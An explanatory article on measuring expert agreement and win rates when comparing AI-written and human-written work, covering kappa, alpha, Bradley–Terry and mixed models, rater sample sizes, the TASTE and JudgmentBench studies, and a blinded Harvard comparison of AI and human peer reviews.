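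Medical researchers face this problem when they compare two kinds of scan, because several radiologists read images of the same patients. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, ask researchers to decide whether the readers, the patients or both are *random*, meaning a sample from a larger group, or *fixed*, meaning the only ones the conclusion covers. In these terms, the interval of 54% to 76% treats the pairs as random and the experts as fixed. The calculation based on the three experts' own win rates treats the experts as random and the pairs as fixed, so its result applies to other experts judging the same 40 pairs. Covering both new experts and new pairs raises the standard error again, from 11.5 to 12.4 points.

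Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any conclusion about readers in general. With fewer, they advise treating the readers as fixed and claiming only that the result holds for those readers, which they consider a useful first step. Liu and colleagues' interval supports only this limited claim, because it accounts for chance in the choice of patients but not in the choice of the two raters. The same limit matters for King and Worthington's test at Harvard, where the AI reviews won 26 of 30 judgements by former editors.

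Narrowing a claim always makes the result look more precise. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows this with simulated scores from three AI models that rate language learners' messages. The reliability of the scores (1 is perfect) is 0.93 if the three models represent AI models in general and 0.98 if the claim covers only those three. Both figures are correct, and Kishore asks researchers to state which claim they are making.

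### Measuring agreement

Experts A and B chose the same evaluation in 28 of the 40 pairs, the automated one in 24 and the expert-written one in 4. Their raw agreement is therefore 70%, but both usually chose the automated evaluation, so they would often have agreed by chance.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

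A chose the automated evaluation 85% of the time and B 65% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, they would both choose it in 0.85 × 0.65 = 55.25% of pairs and both reject it in 0.15 × 0.35 = 5.25%, for an expected agreement of 60.5%. They actually agreed on 70%, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.605) / (1 − 0.605), or 0.24. This means A and B achieved only about a quarter of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

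Part of the shortfall arises because A chose the automated evaluation on eight more pairs than B did, so they had to disagree on at least eight pairs. Given their totals, kappa could be at most 0.49.

Raw agreement and kappa can also rank pairs of experts differently. A and C agree less often than A and B, on 60% of comparisons, but their kappa is slightly higher, at 0.25, because they would agree less often by chance. Liu and colleagues' two raters agreed on 58–64% of comparisons, depending on the question, with kappas of 0.36 to 0.41. Those raters could also answer that they had no preference, and two raters are less likely to match by chance when they use more answers.

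A low kappa doesn't necessarily weaken a win rate. Suppose two experts each prefer the automated evaluation in 38 of 40 pairs, but their two exceptions are different pairs. They agree on 90% of pairs, slightly less than the 90.5% expected by chance, so kappa is slightly negative. The win rate is still 95% for each expert, and the low kappa reflects only that their exceptions differ. Two experts who each choose the automated evaluation in the same half of the pairs have a perfect kappa but a win rate of 50%. Readers need both figures, because kappa measures agreement about individual pairs and the win rate measures the overall preference.

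Kappa in this form works for two raters who judge the same pairs. *Krippendorff's alpha* extends the idea to any number of raters, to scores as well as choices, and to tests in which some raters skip some pairs:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. In the invented test, each of the 40 pairs allows three comparisons between experts (A with B, A with C, and B with C), making 120 comparisons. The experts differ in 38 of them, so *D*ₒ is 0.317. *D*ₑ is the chance that two votes drawn at random from the experts' 120 votes differ, with one for an automated evaluation and the other for an expert-written one. That chance is 2 × 78 × 42 / (120 × 119), or 0.459. Alpha is therefore 0.31. Unlike kappa, alpha uses the experts' pooled votes to calculate chance disagreement, so it counts a difference in their general leanings as disagreement.

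A single alpha value doesn't show where disagreement comes from. In Kishore's simulated data, alpha was between 0.91 and 0.94 when one AI model rated the same messages repeatedly with the same instructions. When Kishore also counted differences between models and between equally acceptable instructions as error, the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74. Kishore also built a bias towards longer messages into the AI scores, which the measures of agreement did not reveal. Similarly, human raters who all prefer padded reviews would show high agreement despite sharing that bias.

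### Combining the votes

Experts A, B and C split two to one on 19 of the 40 pairs. Researchers can combine the votes in several ways, and the method they choose affects the win rate they report.

Under majority rule, the automated evaluation wins 25 of 40 pairs, or 62.5%. Zhao and colleagues used this rule for the literature reviews that several of their experts had judged. It suits a panel that must reach one decision per item, but it treats a two-to-one split like a unanimous vote. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* gives an example of two texts that get the same majority label, although raters favour that label much more clearly for one text than for the other. Majority rule can also exaggerate a small preference. If three experts each prefer the automated evaluation 60% of the time, independently of one another, it wins the majority vote in 65% of pairs. With five such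 experts, it wins in 68%.

Averaging keeps the split votes and gives 65% in the invented test, but it requires a decision about weights when some experts judge more pairs than others. If A had judged 80 pairs instead of 40 and still preferred the automated evaluation in 85% of them, the average over all judgements would rise to 70%, while the average over experts would stay at 65%. The average over experts is better if the aim is to learn what experts think, because it counts each expert equally. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend avoiding the problem by giving every rater an equal share of the work. They studied professional translators who rated machine translations, and found that some were consistently harsher than others.

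In adjudication, an extra expert decides the pairs on which the first experts disagree. Suppose A and B judge every pair and C judges only the 12 on which they differ. The win rate is 62.5%, the same as under majority rule, but this takes 92 judgements instead of 120. Another procedure sends every split pair to a senior expert who can overrule the majority. In the invented test, the senior expert would decide 19 pairs, and the win rate could be anywhere from 42.5% to 90%. If the senior expert judged as A does, it would be 85%, the same as A's. Adjudication can make sense when there is a fact to establish, such as whether a proof contains an error, but for preferences it replaces the disagreement with one person's taste.

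Reporting each expert's result requires no rule. "85%, 65% and 45%" takes no more room than "65%, with three experts", and it lets a reader calculate the interval for experts in general. Liu and colleagues gave part of this information by stating that each of their two raters favoured the new summaries on all three questions. With dozens of raters, a chart of their individual win rates would give the same information.

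### Models for larger tests

Simple percentages become awkward when a test compares several AI systems and human experts, because not every source meets every other source equally often. One that mostly faced weak opponents will have a flattering win rate. The *Bradley–Terry model* allows for this by giving each source *i* a strength *μ*ᵢ, estimated from all the comparisons together:

*P*(a rater prefers *i* to *j*) = exp(*μ*ᵢ) / (exp(*μ*ᵢ) + exp(*μ*ⱼ))

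A source's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its strength and its opponent's, so two sources of equal strength each have a 50% chance. Researchers can therefore set the strength of one source, such as the human experts, to zero and measure the others against it.

Suppose raters prefer system X to the experts in 65% of comparisons (odds of 1.86) and system Y to system X in 60% (odds of 1.5). Under the model the odds multiply, giving 2.79, so raters should prefer Y to the experts about 74% of the time, even if nobody has compared them directly. This inference can be wrong because, as Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, preferences can be circular when different qualities matter in different comparisons. Raters might prefer Y to X for its clarity and X to the experts for its thoroughness, yet prefer the experts to Y because Y makes mistakes.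 A test meant mainly to compare AI with experts should therefore include many direct comparisons between them.

Zhao and colleagues used the model to rank human-written literature reviews against those of nine AI systems, and converted the strengths to Elo ratings. Human drafts came first for overall usefulness with 1,669 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came second with 1,449. On the usual Elo scale, a 220-point gap means an expert would prefer the human draft about 78% of the time.

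Extended versions of the Bradley–Terry model treat a tie as a separate outcome instead of half a win for each side. Cattelan compares the two approaches in the closely related Thurstone model, which uses a normal curve to turn differences in strength into probabilities. The data are from a survey of 303 students in Vienna who chose between universities for a term abroad. Of these, 186 preferred London to Paris, 91 preferred Paris and 26 had no preference. The Thurstone model gives London a 66% chance of being preferred if ties are split in half. If ties are a separate outcome, it gives 61% for London, 28% for Paris and 11% for no preference. The universities ranked in the same order both ways, though Cattelan warns that the order can change when ties are common.

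The basic Bradley–Terry model treats every comparison as independent, which brings back the problem with the first interval in the invented test. A *mixed logistic model* deals with it by including the raters and the pairs. For one automated and one expert-written evaluation per pair, a simple version is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* + *u*ᵣ + *v*ᵢ + *γx*

The left-hand side is the log-odds that rater *r* prefers the automated evaluation in pair *i*. It is zero when the chance is 50%. The terms on the right are:

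- *β*, the preference of a typical rater on a typical pair
- *u*ᵣ, the rater's own leaning towards or away from automated evaluations
- *v*ᵢ, how far this particular pair favours the automated side
- *γx*, the effect of presentation order, where *x* is ½ if the automated evaluation is on the left and −½ if it is on the right

The order term works like home advantage in models of sports results, which Cattelan also describes. If *γ* is 0.2, an automated evaluation that would otherwise have an even chance wins 52.5% of the time on the left and 47.5% on the right. To compare several sources, researchers replace *β* with the difference between two Bradley–Terry strengths. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses a related model for AI systems that answer the same questions, and shows that Miller's cluster corrections are special cases of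 it. According to the paper, the results depend on including the right terms, and its own first attempt did not include them.

The model treats *u*ᵣ and *v*ᵢ as draws from two bell curves and estimates the width of each. The width of the curve for *u*ᵣ determines how far the result applies to other experts, and three experts are too few to estimate it. In Kishore's simulation of a similar problem, the estimated variance between three AI models' average scores was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136, so the top was about 200 times the bottom. Kishore suggests Bayesian methods, which add prior information about plausible values, or treating the three as fixed, but a more elaborate model can't replace the information that more raters would provide.

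### More raters or more pairs?

Researchers who want a narrower interval can recruit more experts or collect more pairs. The invented data show how much each would help. Analysis of variance divides the variation in the 120 votes into 0.037 for differences between experts, 0.085 for differences between pairs, and 0.121 for everything else, mostly an expert's particular opinion of a particular pair. If *R* experts share *J* judgements of *N* pairs equally, then

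(standard error)² = 0.037/*R* + 0.085/*N* + 0.121/*J*

More pairs reduce the second term and usually the third, but only more experts reduce the first.

| Design | Judgements | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 experts judge the same 40 pairs | 120 | 12.4 |
| 3 experts judge the same 400 pairs | 1,200 | 11.2 |
| 12 experts judge 10 pairs each, 3 experts per pair | 120 | 7.9 |
| 12 experts judge 10 pairs each, 1 expert per pair | 120 | 6.9 |
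| 120 experts judge 1 pair each, all different | 120 | 4.5 |

Having the original three experts judge ten times as many pairs would barely reduce the standard error, which would stay above 11.1 points however many pairs they judged. Dividing the original 120 judgements among 12 experts would reduce it far more without any extra reading, and would also cut the multiplier for the interval from 4.3 to about 2.2. Even so, 12 experts who judged 120 different pairs would give an interval of roughly 50% to 80%. The estimated variance between experts, 0.037, comes from just three people, so in a real study it would be only a rough guide for planning the next test.

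Hillis and Schartz found the same pattern in real data from radiologists who looked for aortic tears on two kinds of MRI scan. They calculated how many patients a new study would need to have an 80% chance of detecting a given difference in accuracy. A study with six radiologists would need 170 patients, and one with five would need 213. With three radiologists, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. If the conclusion covered only the five radiologists in the study, 126 patients would be enough.

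Published advice on how many ratings to collect per item seems contradictory. Riley and colleagues recommend one, so that a fixed budget covers as many items as possible. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, recommend more. Part of the difference comes from what they studied. Riley and colleagues simulated repeat studies by drawing on the same six or seven translators each time, so they tested whether a small, stable team would reach the same ranking again. Pandita and colleagues used data on offensive or unsafe text, where people disagree a great deal, and wanted results that would hold for other raters.

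Pandita and colleagues also measured the effect of ignoring who gave each rating. In one dataset, 123 people all rated the same 350 conversations. The researchers repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 ratings and used them to compare two simulated AI models, one slightly worse than the other. The difference in accuracy had a *p*-value of 0.045 when the analysis accounted for who gave each rating and 0.019 when it did not, so ignoring the raters made the evidence look stronger than it was. In another dataset, where the same people rated batches of 20 comments, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures.

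For a win rate, the number of experts in the whole test matters more than the number who judge each pair. In the table, 12 experts do slightly better when each judges different pairs than when three of them judge each pair. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) supports spreading the work. In its simulations with three datasets, spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 cases, and the difference was significant in 14, though according to the paper this isn't a universal rule. Some overlap is still necessary, because researchers can't calculate kappa or alpha if no two experts judge the same pair.

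The number of raters needed also depends on how many systems are compared and how closely matched they are. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), which compared computer-generated speech in Indian languages, needed 100 to 200 listeners for a stable ranking of five to seven systems. Most researchers could not recruit that many specialists, and a test with a small panel will probably detect only large and widely shared preferences.

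Several experts per pair are worth the cost when researchers need a dependable verdict on each pair, for example to check whether an AI judge gets that pair right. The *Spearman–Brown formula* gives the reliability of an average of *k* ratings when *ρ* is the correlation between two raters:

reliability = *kρ* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

*PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI drawing, applies the Spearman-Brown formula to human ratings of creativity. Two people's scores for a drawing had a correlation of 0.39, and averaging eight ratings raised the reliability to 0.84. For the invented experts, whose scores have a correlation of 0.4, averaging three ratings gives a reliability of 0.67 and averaging five gives 0.77. The formula works only if the raters' errors are independent. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found that nine AI judges made such similar mistakes that together they provided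 only about as much information as two independent votes.

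## Why experts disagree, and what raises agreement

Recruiting more experts makes a win rate more precise, but it doesn't explain why they disagree. Two experts may choose different evaluations because one read carelessly, or because they understood the question differently, know different things, or want different things from an evaluation. Careful design can reduce some of this disagreement, but researchers should report the rest because it is part of what experts think.

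Experts often disagree when they judge research. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites several studies in which the reliability of a single reviewer's rating was only about 0.2 out of 1, though other studies found much more agreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, searched 134,991 grant reviews from four Norwegian funders for factors that predict agreement, including the reviewers' experience and expertise. Most of the effects they found were small. It is easier to learn why experts disagree by listening to them argue than by studying their scores.

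### Noise, knowledge and values

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score short research proposals alone and then discuss their differences in pairs. Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 summarised transcripts of the discussions and sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
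| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how far the proposals answered the prompt | 5% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| They had different expectations, such as whether a technique would work | 23% |
| They gave different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| Other | 19% |

The shares are rough because an AI model assigned them and a disagreement can have several causes. Misreadings, confusing text and doubts about the prompt account for 28% of the disagreements. These disagreements are noise, because a researcher who noticed the problem would not defend their verdict.

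Noise pulls a win rate towards 50%. If raters would prefer the automated evaluation in a share *p* of pairs when they judge properly, but in effect guess in a share *e* of them, then

observed win rate = (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*/2

With *p* at 75% and *e* at 28%, the observed win rate is 68%. Adding raters who guess just as often would only measure the 68% more precisely. In an extreme case, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare human-written proposals with AI-written ones. Each side won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time. Baig and colleagues attributed the result mostly to noise, so the even score is not evidence that the proposals were equally good.

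Raters often don't notice that a question is ambiguous. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that people were about nine times as likely to depart from the consensus label on ambiguous items, yet less likely to think their own answers were mistaken. The figure is partly circular, because the study used the pattern of answers to identify ambiguous items. Still, if raters interpret a question differently, telling them to be more careful won't help, and the question needs to be reworded.

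If raters disagree because only one of them knows of a paper that makes a proposal redundant, the other can read it and reconsider. A disagreement about whether a technique will work may last until someone tries it. Baig and colleagues recommend giving researchers proposals from their own narrow fields, which should help with missing knowledge, but the researchers may still disagree about what will work.

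Experts can disagree because they value different things, even when they have all read carefully and know the same facts. In one of the recorded discussions, two researchers considered a plan to check whether jailbreaks, prompts that get past an AI model's safeguards, leave detectable traces. One liked it as a simple first step, while the other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal. They understood each other's reasons but kept their original rankings.

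Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found a sharper conflict among three psychiatrists who rated 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes and used the same detailed scoring guide, but the reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the criterion. It was lowest for whether an answer was clear about the AI's limits. On that criterion, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5. Another gave 170 answers a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2.

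Interviews explained why the psychiatrists' scores differed. The strict psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional. The lenient one accepted an answer that suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which reflects neither standard. Jafari and colleagues could have removed the disagreement by writing one standard into the scoring guide, but then they would have decided what a good answer is instead of learning it from psychiatrists.

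A paired comparison would cancel the strict psychiatrist's low marks, since they apply to both evaluations, but it wouldn't remove the effect of experts' different priorities. Suppose experts who value thoroughness prefer automated evaluations 90% of the time, and experts who value brevity prefer them 20% of the time. Automated evaluations would have a win rate of 62% if 60% of the panel valued thoroughness, and 48% if only 40% did. Both figures are correct, but they differ only because of who was on the panel. Reporting each group's preferences separately would be more useful than reporting only the overall win rate.

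Differences in values can be hard to tell from noise, because people don't reliably describe their own standards. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, asked nine experts to describe the criteria they had used to score business proposals, then adjusted a small language model to predict each expert's scores. Adding the stated criteria to basic facts about the expert's background made the predictions worse for seven of the nine and better for only one. The small model or the method of adjusting it may explain this, but the experts may also have been rationalising, since they wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals. A verdict that stays the same after rereading and discussion is better evidence of a real difference in values than an explanation alone.

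### Does discussion raise agreement?

TASTE tests whether AI models can predict which research proposals experts prefer. The experts compared proposals, not evaluations of them, but the study is useful here because it measured their agreement before and after discussion.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, each describing a research need. For each prompt, four researchers from a group of ten, with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between the pairs rather than within them, which was a good choice because two people who have just talked may agree out of politeness.

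| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Agreement across all preferences didn't rise after discussion. The headline rise from 53% to 68% compares all preferences before discussion with only the confident ones afterwards. Discussion may have helped the researchers recognise which of their judgements to trust, without improving their judgements overall.

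Even the rise among confident preferences, from 59% to 68%, is uncertain because it rests on 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after. If those were all independent, the margin of error on the nine-point difference would be about 17 points either way. The rise was larger, from 59% to 79%, among confident preferences between proposals from different prompts with scores at least two points apart, but these comparisons reuse the same scores many times. Baig and colleagues also averaged the two partners' original scores, which gave 57%. That suggests the conversation added something that averaging did not, but again there were few comparisons.

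Research funders have used discussion for much longer. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, discussion generally brings reviewers' scores closer together, but some studies estimate that it changes the funding decision in only 10–13% of cases. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites studies in which discussion reduced disagreement within a panel without making the final score more reliable, so agreement within one panel is weak evidence that another panel would agree with it.

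Discussion among raters is still worth trying in a blinded test, since it can expose misreadings. Researchers should first record each rater's independent choice, then report the results from before and after the discussion. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the raters corrected mistakes or followed the most persuasive rater.

### Is ten minutes enough?

The researchers in TASTE had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone and another 60 minutes to discuss them, an average of six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it. The proposals were about 280 words long, so the researchers could read each one more than once but had hardly any time to look up earlier work or think through an experiment.

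The limited time is a serious objection to treating the scores as the researchers' considered opinions. The misreadings and gaps in knowledge of earlier work are what one would expect from people in a hurry, and 53% may well understate how often unhurried experts would agree. More time might help less with differences in expectations and priorities, which caused 44% of the disagreements. It could even reveal new disagreements, if researchers who looked more closely found different reasons for concern. It's hard to say how much haste reduced agreement without a version of the study that varies the time.

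### Keeping only the clear cases

To turn the scores into a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues needed pairs of proposals with a clear winner. They kept a pair only if one researcher was strongly confident in both scores after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs. The final set had 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

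Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would choose the correct answer 77% of the time. Most pairs combine proposals from different prompts, and often no researcher outside the original discussion had scored both. They therefore drew one outside researcher's score for each proposal at random, sometimes from two different people, and checked which was higher. The estimate covers 85 pairs because the other seven produced only ties. On the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had scored both proposals, they report 83% agreement. Without the four most common proposals, the estimate falls to about 70%.

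"Accuracy" here means agreement with a colleague's choice. Two of the ten researchers supplied the correct answers for 65 of the 92 pairs, and four supplied none. If those two have unusual tastes, a model could be marked wrong for judging as most researchers would.

Selecting confident judgements makes the test easier for people and less like real work, in which many choices are close, so the 77% shouldn't be quoted as the accuracy of researchers in general. But TASTE also kept pairs on which people disagreed. Most outside verdicts supported the correct answer on 63 pairs and opposed it on 16. The verdicts were evenly split on six pairs and gave no preference on seven. Some selection is reasonable, because a pair that experts decide by guessing can't show whether a model has good judgement.

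Keeping only the pairs on which all experts agree is harder to justify in a test of which evaluations experts prefer. In the invented test with experts A, B and C, the automated evaluations had a win rate of 65% over all 40 pairs. Keeping only the 21 unanimous pairs would raise the win rate to 81% and make agreement perfect by construction, without any change in the experts' opinions.

Expert judgement may also matter most for the discarded items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that two experts agreed on the label for a text 93% of the time in general, but only 60% when AI models disagreed about it. A test without those texts would make both the experts and the models look more dependable than they are. Researchers who want to show results for clear cases can report them beside the result for all pairs, with the number of pairs left out.

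### How the AI models did

Baig and colleagues gave 19 AI models the same scoring instructions as the researchers and had them predict the preferred proposal in each of the 92 pairs, where guessing would score 50%. They averaged each model's predictions over both orders of presentation, with and without the original prompts.

| Developer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5 60%, Sonnet 4.6 56%, Haiku 4.5 56%, Opus 4.8 55%, Opus 4.5 54%, Sonnet 5 52%, Opus 5 51%, Opus 4.7 49%, Opus 4.6 45% |
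| Moonshot | Kimi K3 59% |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 58% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash 56%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 41% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max 52% |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 51% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, GPT-5.6 Terra 48%, GPT-5.6 Luna 48% |
| Zhipu | GLM 5.2 46% |

Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the order of the models means little. Fable 5 scored barely above chance, and the best of 19 random guessers could easily do as well. But its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which is some evidence of real skill.

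The instructions told raters not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models often did when both proposals came from the same prompt. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs from different prompts and 31% on the 18 pairs from the same prompt. Hiding the prompt raised the accuracy of five leading models on those 18 pairs by an average of 17 percentage points.

Comparing the models' scores with the researchers' 77% favours the researchers in one respect, because they had discussed the proposals and the models worked alone. The models' scores also cannot be compared with the researchers' 53% agreement before discussion, because that figure comes from a different and less selective set of pairs. The results support only the claim that models working alone did worse on these pairs than researchers who had discussed the proposals.

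### Does choosing work better than scoring?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, tested whether it matters how experts are asked to judge answers. They recruited 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, to judge AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as finding weaknesses in a motion. For some tasks, the lawyers scored three answers against a rubric, a list of criteria other legal experts had written for that task. For others, they compared two answers at a time and chose the better one. The group used both methods across the 30 tasks, but no lawyer used both on the same task.

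Yang and colleagues had no answer key, so they made one by telling Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers of "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" quality. They then checked how often comparisons and rubric scores put the answers in that order. The lawyers chose the answer from the higher level in 66.9% of comparisons. That answer got the higher rubric score in 54.2% of cases, with ties counted as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

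The difference looks far larger in the study's best-known figures, a rank correlation of 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. Yang and colleagues pooled the judgements on each task, ranked the three levels and calculated *Spearman's rank correlation*:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a level's intended rank and the rank it received, and *n* is 3. The intended order scores 1, an order with two neighbouring levels swapped scores 0.5, and a complete reversal scores −1. The published figures are averages over the 30 tasks.

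Pooling judgements explains much of the gap between the 66.9% figure for individual choices and the correlation of 0.908. There were about 17 judgements for each pair of levels on each task. If each is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 93% of the time. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang pointed out that raters who are right only 51% of the time would produce a near-perfect ranking if there were enough of them. Because the correlation reflects the pooled judgements of a large panel, the 66.9% is a better guide to how reliable one lawyer's choice is.

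Adding raters doesn't improve a rubric in the same way, because everyone using it misses the same things. When Yang and colleagues compared pairs of answers from different levels on a single criterion, the two answers received the same points about three-quarters of the time. A better rubric might have distinguished them more often.

None of this shows that lawyers agree more when they choose between answers than when they score them. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time. However, they usually saw different versions of the answers. Two lawyers judged an identical comparison in only three cases, too few to measure agreement properly.

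### Can a built-in order stand for quality?

A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience thought the differences between the levels resembled those in junior lawyers' work. An AI judge, GPT-5.4, preferred "excellent" answers to "good" ones in 69 of 100 pairs, and "good" to "intermediate" in 67. So the levels probably differed on average, but an "excellent" answer wasn't necessarily better than the "good" one it was paired with, and lawyers who chose the lower-level answer may sometimes have been right.

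Length is a bigger problem. The answer from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a rater who always picked the longer answer would have scored almost perfectly. The lawyers evidently didn't do that, but length may have influenced them, as it influenced raters of the padded peer reviews at NeurIPS.

To find out, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their pairs again, with the "excellent" answer unchanged and a new, longer version of the weaker one. The "excellent" answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If *Q* is the advantage from everything except length and *L* is the advantage from being longer, a simple model gives

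50% + *Q* + *L* = 70.3%

50% + *Q* − *L* = 43.7%

Solving these gives 13.3 points for length and 7.0 for everything else. Between answers of equal length, the "excellent" one would win about 57% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics, though the two figures come from different sets of judgements. This assumes that lengthening the weaker answer changed nothing else about it. The longer version may also have contained more useful analysis, in which case some of the 13.3 points reflect quality.

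The most experienced lawyers agreed least often with the built-in order. Those with 20 or more years of practice chose the higher level 55.7% of the time, compared with about 74% for those with seven years or less. The senior group had only seven lawyers, and they may have read less carefully. They may also have had a different idea of good legal work from the one in the instructions to Claude.

Those instructions raised or lowered six qualities together, including depth, precision and completeness. Real evaluations are more mixed. One review may be thorough but vague, and another may find the fatal flaw but miss everything else. Yang and colleagues tested mixed answers only with an AI judge, which still recovered the intended order more often by comparing answers (58% of the time) than by scoring them (45%). Such pairs would bring back the disagreement over values among human experts that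 a single scale from "intermediate" to "excellent" leaves out.

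## Blinded tests of whole peer reviews

Real peer reviews have no built-in order of quality, unlike Yang and colleagues' legal answers, and researchers comparing AI reviews with human ones have reached opposite conclusions. The Harvard test produced the result most favourable to AI. The former editors' verdicts were a small part of that study, in which an AI judge made most of the comparisons and the researchers also checked the reviews' claims against the papers.

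### The reviews at Harvard

King and Worthington released their paper on 22 October 2026 and revised it six days later. They used every eligible draft that rapidPeer had received between 2019 and 2026, 124 in all. Ten drafts had two human reviews, which made 134 pairs to compare.

Specialists in each field chose the reviewers, who knew that a good review would probably bring them more paid work. The reviewers were told to be comprehensive and to help the author revise, not to decide whether the draft was good enough for a particular journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey a week after receiving a review, 65 rated its quality as high or very high. Former editors of major journals told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

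"At their best" in the paper's title refers to these good working conditions. Unlike Kim and colleagues, who compared AI reviewers with the top-rated human, King and Worthington did not pick the best of several reviews for each draft. Most drafts had only one human review.

Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every draft in two conditions. In the *matched* condition, it had no tools and received the anonymised draft and the same guidelines as the human reviewers. The human reviewers had a small advantage because they could also open supplementary files. In the *tuned* condition, Claude followed a prompt written specially for it and could search the web, which it did 12.4 times per review on average. According to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the first version of the paper, the prompt's instructions were to look for earlier research that the author had missed,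 link to every source, begin with the two or three most important problems and avoid padding.

King and Worthington wrote the tuned prompt before any judging, left the judging criteria out of it, and never adjusted it in response to scores. They generated only one review per draft in each condition, so they could not choose the best of several.

Claude still had one advantage because it could search the web in 2026. It could cite research from 2023, which a specialist who reviewed a draft in 2019 could not, and it might even have found the published version of the draft. King and Worthington tested whether Claude benefited from having seen published versions in its training data. Without web access, its reviews scored 8.2 out of 10 on drafts from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 on drafts from 2025 and 2026, so memory doesn't seem to explain its performance. But this test doesn't cover what Claude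 found by searching.

### What the AI judge preferred

The AI judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so no model judged the work of its own developer. It first decided which of seven areas applied to each draft: theory and ideas, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. It then compared the two reviews overall and in each relevant area, and gave each review scores from 0 to 10. King and Worthington ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the reviews, and counted a win only if GPT-5.5 chose the same review both times.

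In the tuned condition, GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs, regardless of which review came first. The other two pairs were undecided because its choice changed with the order. The AI's win rate is 98.5% if undecided pairs count as losses, 99.3% if they count as half a win each, and 100% if they are left out.

The revised paper is inconsistent about this result. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the main text and a table give 132 wins in 132 decided pairs, while the main figure appears to show 134 out of 134, and that the paper doesn't explain the difference. 字母榜's *陶哲轩尴尬了，哈佛研究显示AI审稿比专家强* (2026), another Chinese report, gives 134 out of 134 as the result for the matched condition, so the figure may show that condition. The discrepancy makes no practical difference, because the human reviews won no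 comparisons in either condition.

On average, Claude's reviews scored 8.7 and the human reviews 6.0. 新智元 reports that Claude won all decided comparisons on methods, weaknesses and sources, 99% of them on figures and tables, and 92% on each of the other three areas. The score gap was largest for sources (9.55 against 4.73) and for figures and tables (7.57 against 2.95).

Claude's perfect record on sources depended on the tuned setup, probably on web access, since it won only 62% of those comparisons in the matched condition. The human scores for figures were low partly because many reviewers didn't mention any. A specialist who thought the figures were fine may have seen no reason to discuss them, but GPT-5.5 would still have given the review a low score there.

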